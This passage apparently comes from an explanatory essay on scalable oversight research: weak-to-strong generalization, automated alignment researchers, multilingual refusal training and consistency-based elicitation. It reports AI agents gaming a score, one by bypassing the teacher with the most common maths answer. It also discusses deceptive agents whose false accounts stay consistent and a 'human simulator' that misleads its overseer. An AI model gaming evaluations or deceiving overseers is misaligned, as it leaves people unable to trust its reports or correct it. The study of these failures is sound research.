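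Another kind of experiment uses a weak model in place of the human. Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, the researchers first train a small model on correct answers, and this becomes the teacher. They then train a large model on the teacher's answers, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. The result is the share of the performance gap recovered:

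PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that learned to imitate its teacher perfectly would score 0, like a human simulator that repeats every human mistake. A score above 0 means the student was more accurate than the answers it learned from, presumably because it already knew something about the subject.

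A person overseeing a far more capable model needs this to work across a wide gap in capability. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that its method brought larger improvements when teacher and student were closer in size. That is discouraging, though the paper tested only small models.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares the PGR that human researchers and AI agents reached on a task of choosing the better of two chat responses. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

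The agents needed correct answers to reach a PGR of 0.97, even if the student hardly seems to have. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the agents never saw the answer key but could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score computed from it. They could therefore keep whatever worked and drop the rest, which nobody could do for Klingon. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's ordinary training system, the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance.

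Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries because they could read what the agents had done.

### From English to Slovenian

Most safety training is in English, but companies release the models in dozens of languages that few of their staff can read. Researchers can test how training carries over from cases that people checked by seeing whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Slovenian. Refusing is simpler than reporting honestly, but people who read Slovenian can measure the result.

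Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with versions of Meta's Llama models that other people had modified to remove the tendency to refuse. They trained these models on examples of good and bad responses to harmful requests and tested them in 12 European languages. The larger model answered 67.9% of harmful requests before training and an average of 5.1% after training in English only. After that training, the figure was close to zero in English, but 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian.

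Most of the training carried over, and the failures were concentrated in languages with less training text. Training in all 12 languages brought the average down to 0.5%, but it also used 12 times as many examples, so the variety of languages may not explain the whole difference. The smaller Llama model did slightly better with English only (2.5%) than with all 12 languages (3.5%), so a larger model is not always better at applying what it learned in English to other languages.

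These figures may overstate how well English-only training works. The original Llama models refused most harmful requests in all 12 languages, and some of the training behind those refusals may have survived the removal. AI judges decided which responses were harmful, and they may be less reliable in Slovenian.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such gaps. Inside the models, harmful requests in languages with little training text were only weakly connected to the patterns associated with harm in English. This correlation does not prove that the weak connection causes the failures. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) trains in 60 languages and requires that a request's harmful purpose survive translation, which someone must be able to check.

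Research on Claude's character has produced similarly mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is very different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on that test but not their behaviour in separate audits. Seven months later, in the update on Anthropic's interpretability work, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

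The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found some kinds of training that carried over and one that did not, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. For a principal with no trusted reader, the training that did not carry over is the most worrying part, because it still produced a good test score. The researchers discovered the failure through audits whose results they could read.

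### What consistency adds

Someone who cannot check any single answer can still check whether the answers fit together. They can ask what a Klingon word means in 50 different sentences, or ask whether one event happened before another and later ask the reverse. A model that made up each answer independently would soon contradict itself. If it guessed "yes" or "no" at random on 20 pairs of questions whose answers must be opposite, it would have about one chance in a million of avoiding a contradiction.

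Anthropic has used a simple consistency check to test for dishonesty. Researchers ask a model a question in a neutral setting, then ask it again after telling it to protect a client's public image. If the answers conflict and the model insists on the second, something is wrong, whether or not it counts as lying. The check does not catch a model that gives the same false answer both times.

Consistency can also replace human labels in training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a large set of statements as true or false, and then searched for the set of labels with the highest score on

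α × Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where *yᵢ* is the label of statement *xᵢ* and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that they all reflect one idea. The penalty for contradictions is needed because calling every statement true would also make the labels easy to predict.

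Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct answers, on school mathematics and on questions about common misconceptions. In judging which of two blog posts a man had written, the method was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. These results are good evidence that models contain something close to a concept of truth, and that a search for consistency can find it without human help.

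But the search finds whichever consistent idea is most prominent in the model, which may not be the one the principal wants. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than chance at predicting this reader's choices, because nothing in the model connects the sun with good poetry.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in more realistic tasks. They had models choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and added a note that some character agreed with one of the two, picked at random. The note lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them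 by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics.

More encouragingly, what a simple detector learned from trivial questions carried over to a hard and very different task. Canavan and colleagues trained the detector to read a model's activations, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then used it to look for malicious computer commands. Given one malicious and one harmless sequence, it ranked them correctly 87% of the time with a large Llama model, but only 67% with a small one. But Canavan and colleagues could measure this only because they knew which commands were malicious, and they warn that without such knowledge a method could fail silently until it failed catastrophically.

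### False accounts that pass every check

Consistency checks work best against carelessness, because an agent that makes up answers as it goes will have trouble keeping them consistent. They can also reveal an honest misunderstanding if it contradicts something else the agent says. A deceptive agent has to extend its story with every new question, while an honest one can just report what it has worked out. This is the best reason to hope that, with enough linked questions, honesty is the easiest way to pass.

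Some false accounts stay consistent without any such effort. The swap of "left" and "right" never produces a contradiction, because both words change places in every sentence. The human simulator in the vault is also consistent, because it gives the answers that a person who believed the video would give, such as that the diamond is on its stand, that light is reflecting off it and that a scale underneath would show its weight. Sorting statements by political leaning can also give a consistent set of labels. And a false claim about something unconnected to any other question, such as the name of a Klingon's grandmother, can't contradict another answer.

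A new kind of observation might expose these accounts, though more questions of the same kind will not. If a Klingon pointed to one side while saying the word, that would settle whether it meant left or right, and someone who walked into the vault could see the picture in front of the camera. The principal can therefore ask the agent to predict things that nobody can observe yet but somebody will be able to observe later, and record the predictions before that happens.

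Friedl and colleagues give an example from astronomy. Urbain Le Verrier calculated Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found the planet within about one degree. Le Verrier later explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. That explanation also fitted the observations, but Vulcan did not exist.
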